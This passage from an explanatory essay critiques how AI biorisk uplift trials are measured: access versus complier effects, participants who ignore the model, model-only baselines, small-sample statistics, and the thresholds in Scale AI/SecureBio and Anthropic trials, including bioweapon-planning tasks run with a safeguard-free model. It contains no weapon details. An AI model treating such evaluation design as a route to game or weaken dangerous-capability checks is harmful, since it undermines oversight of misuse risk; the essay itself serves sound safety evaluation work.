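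The access effect is usually the right figure for a release to ordinary users. If 10,000 people like the participants received the model and attempted the task, a 12-point access effect would mean about 1,200 more successes. Applying the 20-point complier effect to all 10,000 would give 2,000, which is too high because 4,000 of them would ignore the model and gain nothing from it.

The complier effect is a better starting point for judging how much the model would help a determined misuser, who will probably use it. But it describes volunteers who chose to use the model during a study, and a misuser may be more persistent, more skilled, or someone who would have ignored the model as a volunteer.

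Public release gives the model to ordinary people and to people who intend serious harm. If the second group is one user in 100,000, the help they receive barely changes the average effect of access, but it may account for most of the danger. A small effect among ordinary people is therefore weak evidence about the risk of misuse.

### If everyone used the model

Neither the access effect nor the complier effect describes what would happen if everyone used the model. In the invented trial, 40% of participants are never-users, and 10% of them succeed. The effect if everyone used the model would be:

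0.6 × 20 points + 0.4 × the never-users' average gain

The trial puts the first part at 12 points. It provides no information about the second part, because the never-users didn't try the model in either arm.

| If never-users had to use the model | Their success rate | Their gain | Effect if everyone used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would all fail | 0% | −10 points | 8 points |
| They would do as well as before | 10% | 0 points | 12 points |
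| They would gain a little | 15% | 5 points | 14 points |
| They would match the compliers who use it | 50% | 40 points | 28 points |
| They would all succeed | 100% | 90 points | 48 points |

Without further assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from 8 to 48 points, even before allowing for sampling error. It reaches the 15-point alarm level if never-users would gain at least 7.5 points.

Researchers can narrow the range with assumptions that readers can judge. If using the model would not lower never-users' average performance, the effect is at least 12 points. If never-users would do no better with the model than compliers do, the effect is at most 28 points. The second assumption is plausible here because never-users do worse than compliers when neither group has AI. It would be a poor assumption in a study where experienced participants are the ones who ignore the model.

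The range is 40 points wide because 40% of participants are never-users, so a study with a smaller share of never-users would have a narrower range. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, where nearly everyone in the AI arm used a model, the range would be less than 10 points wide.

All these figures apply to people who use the model about as well as the study's users did. They don't include what training or practice might add.

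### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

People who use a model can also get much less from it than it could give. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, encouraged novices to use models on biology tasks but did not require it, so their study measures the effect of access with encouragement.

Their headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, though they present it as a multiple of the accuracy of novices with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The two measures differ more when success is common. A rise from 50% to 81% also gives an odds ratio of about 4.2, although accuracy is only 1.6 times as high.

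The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who typically did one long coding or design task each. The other ten, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models in a fixed order. These ten covered six of the eight sets of tasks, 206 questions in all, so much of the evidence comes from a few people who were not randomised.

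Because the same people alternate between working with and without models, a difference in ability between two groups can't explain the result. But participants can foresee their next condition, and what they learn from a model on one task may help them on the next task without it, which would shrink the measured uplift. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, the average score was 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Alternation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It is less clear how well ten people represent other novices.

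The published figures on use are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues logged the messages participants sent through the study's platform and report how many went to each model. They also report that, when models were allowed, participants used a tool for writing long research reports in 37.5% of tasks. They don't report how many tasks participants did without any model when models were allowed.

Participants' notes suggest that nearly everyone with access to a model used it. Of those with access, 93.5% used a model to find information, and 80.5% asked one for a direct answer. (These percentages fit a total of 77, more than the 57 participants, so they probably count some people once for each set of tasks.) If the notes are right, non-use diluted the result very little, and any uplift that participants missed was due to how they used the models.

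### What model-only scores show about skilled use

The table compares assisted novices with models working alone on four of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, on biology research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
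| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average) |

A model-only score estimates what people would achieve by handing over the whole task and copying the answer. If assisted novices score well below that, they can't have been using the model with much skill. Subtracting the comparison group's score from the model-only score gives the uplift from copying. On the pathogen test, novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, so copying from an average model would have added about 31 points, the same as the assisted novices gained.

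The best model's score overestimates how well participants would do by copying a model's answers. The researcher picks that model after grading, but a novice doesn't know in advance which one will do best on a test. Participants may also phrase the question less clearly than the test software does, or give up when a model refuses to answer.

The model-only score isn't an upper limit either, because a skilled person can compare several models, check their claims and correct their mistakes. Novices outscored the models on Humanity's Last Exam, which looks like an example of this, but the evidence is weak. A few participants discovered that the full questions were online, which may account for some of the novices' advantage, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that test early as a result.

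It is uncertain why novices did worse than the models on other tests. According to the notes, 83.1% tried to check what the models told them. Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and suggest that some trusted the models too little. But participants chose how much to defer, so the pattern may partly reflect which questions they found easy. Advice to defer more would also make results worse wherever the model is usually wrong.

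### What top performers show

The best participants' results are also an unreliable guide to what skilled use of the model can achieve, because a high score can come from ability or luck. The AI arm would have a top scorer even if the model had no effect.

The best score in a group also depends on the group's size. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 people will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 6 about 1.3. The larger group will therefore tend to have the higher top score even if the model is useless. Comparing the top halves of the two arms avoids this problem and shows how the model changes the upper part of the range of scores, though the two halves may contain different kinds of people.

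If even one novice with a model writes a plan that experts judge would work, a developer can no longer claim that no novice could write one. Showing that the model made the difference requires a comparison arm large enough to estimate how often people succeed without it.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight people, some with Claude and the rest with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks, so the model had little room to help.

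In several later trials, participants had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only internet resources.

The alarm level for the Opus 4 trial was hard to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that it was five times an internet-only baseline of 25%, which implies a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached it, however well people used the model. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the level was reachable.

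Later trials used different tasks and levels. The table shows four of them, all with people who had PhDs or similar training in biology.

| Model and task | People with the model | People with only the internet | Result that would raise concern | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, creative biology | 20 in both groups together | (see left) | A significant difference, and some people fully succeeding | About twice the score, but no plan that experts broadly judged likely to succeed |
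| Claude Opus 4.6, virology protocol | 10 | 6 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 | 6 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, planning a catastrophe | 10 | None reported | One plan that is credible and owes much to the model | None |

For the virology task, Anthropic compared both models with the same six internet-only participants. It reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those six. However, the alarm level depends only on the assisted group's average, not on uplift, so a group of experts who needed no help could reach it.

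Anthropic had earlier set the threshold at 4.5 failures. In the system card for Opus 4.6, the report it published with that model, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. Opus 4.6 users averaged 6.6 failures, so the change made no difference for that model. Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old threshold but was well above the new one.

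Anthropic announced the new level before it published the Mythos Preview results, and it had a good reason to be stricter. Each critical failure is enough to ruin the whole procedure, so a protocol with four of them would not work. But for the same reason, the average is a poor guide. If 3 people in a group of 12 made no critical failures and the other 9 made four each, the average would be 3.0, which would not trigger the alarm even though a quarter of the group had avoided every critical failure. Anthropic also reports that the best Mythos Preview protocol had two critical failures, which is more informative than the average about the danger that someone writes a working protocol.

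Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself five times. Its attempts averaged 4.0 failures, close to the average of 4.3 for people using the model. On average, then, participants did only slightly worse than if they had copied the model's protocol. The best participant beat all five model-only attempts, which had three to five failures each. That may reflect skill, but the best of 12 people would often beat the best of 5 attempts by luck alone.

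Anthropic's descriptions of these virology trials give the number of participants and the hours they had, but not how many used the model, how much they used it, or whether anyone in the comparison group used AI. Readers therefore can't tell whether an average was disappointing because the model was weak or because participants made little use of it.

### One non-user in a small group

In a group of 12, one person who ignores the model can decide the result. Suppose 11 people use the model and average 1.5 critical failures, while the twelfth works without it and makes 9. The group's average is (11 × 1.5 + 9) ÷ 12 ≈ 2.1, which is above the alarm threshold of 1.8, so the alarm isn't triggered. With one such person among 100, the average would be about 1.6, which would trigger the alarm.

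Dilution would remain in a larger trial. If one participant in twelve still ignored the model, the average would again be 2.1. But the share of participants who ignore the model would vary less by chance. If 10% of people would ignore a model, a group of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them and a 34% chance of including two or more. Two trials of that size can therefore give different averages for equally useful models because one happened to recruit more people who ignore the model.

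This makes comparisons between generations of models unreliable. People with Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures than people with its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6). Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.6 groups had three days for the task, while the Opus 4.5 groups had four. Non-use could also have contributed, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. Assuming people without the model would average about 9 failures, each non-user in a group of ten would raise an average of 5.6 by only about a third of a failure.

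Noncompliance distorts the result even more when it occurs in a small comparison group. In a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven chemists the model and three only the internet. One non-user among the seven would reduce the average gain by a seventh, while one person among the three who secretly used a model and benefited as much as the model users would reduce it by a third.

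Deleting the non-user would bias the comparison. In a trial this small, the researcher can instead publish one row for each participant, without names, showing their arm, how much they used the model, and their score. Readers can then see whether the result depends on one person.

### Pairing participants with AI experts

Anthropic has also designed exercises to reduce non-use. For Mythos 5, it formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced language model user, to plan catastrophic scenarios. In a separate exercise, it paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and asked the pairs to devise a way to protect crops from a disease. Someone on every team knew how to use the model, so both exercises come much closer to skilled use than a trial that gives novices an account.

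These exercises report no group working without the model, so they can't measure uplift directly. In the crop exercise, the teams took 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Nobody did the work without AI to check that estimate.

The exercise compared three teams whose biologists specialised in plant disease with three whose biologists did not. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

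Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a similar exercise with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better. With so few teams, neither ranking is strong evidence.

Seven of nine participants in the September exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Their opinion is worth recording, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the software developers in METR's first experiment did.

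In its decision on Mythos 5.1, since succeeded by version 5.2, Anthropic asked whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of this. The evidence it reports from human participants is mainly the crop exercise and ratings by experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. These experts are there to use the model, so non-use is hardly a problem, but the estimate of uplift depends on their judgement. On a scale from 0 to 4, two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help 3, meaning comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0, so the average of 2 matches none of their ratings.

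Anthropic also says that it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible if the earlier trial was informative. But if that trial was small and didn't record participants' use of the model, the later decision is open to the same doubts.

### What a report should contain

Some details of a biology trial can help an attacker, so developers have good reason to withhold them. Ho and Berg argue that this can't explain every omission, since developers also leave out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. The number of messages participants sent is equally harmless, because a developer can publish it without revealing the task, the grading scheme or any of the model's answers.

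The report also has to state which tools participants in the comparison arm could use. Anthropic, for example, aims to measure uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. If those participants saw AI summaries in today's search results, the experiment would understate uplift over that baseline.

A reader who wants to judge how non-use affected the result needs five further pieces of information, illustrated here with the invented trial:

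- The distribution of use in both arms, including how many people did not use AI at all and which accounts and devices the records cover. In the AI arm, 80 people sent no messages, 60 sent 5 each and 60 sent 35 each. Nobody in the comparison arm could use AI. An average of 12 messages per person would hide the 80 who sent none.
- The definition of a user and the date on which the researcher fixed it, with any later change and the reason for it. Here a user is anyone who sent at least one message during the task, and the researcher registered that definition before recruiting.
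- The effect with everyone counted in the arm they were assigned to. Successes were 68 of 200 in the AI arm and 44 of 200 in the comparison arm, a difference of 12 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 21).
- The complier effect, the share of compliers and the assumptions behind the estimate. The effect is 20 points (6 to 34) among the 60% of people who are compliers. It assumes that access made no difference to the people who ignored the model, so the researcher should add any evidence on whether the arms differed in effort or morale.
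- Every exclusion, with its reason, the number of people in each arm and their results where these exist. The invented trial excluded nobody. If it had dropped the 80 non-users, the report would have to show that 8 of them succeeded, so that readers could put them back and recover the 12 points.
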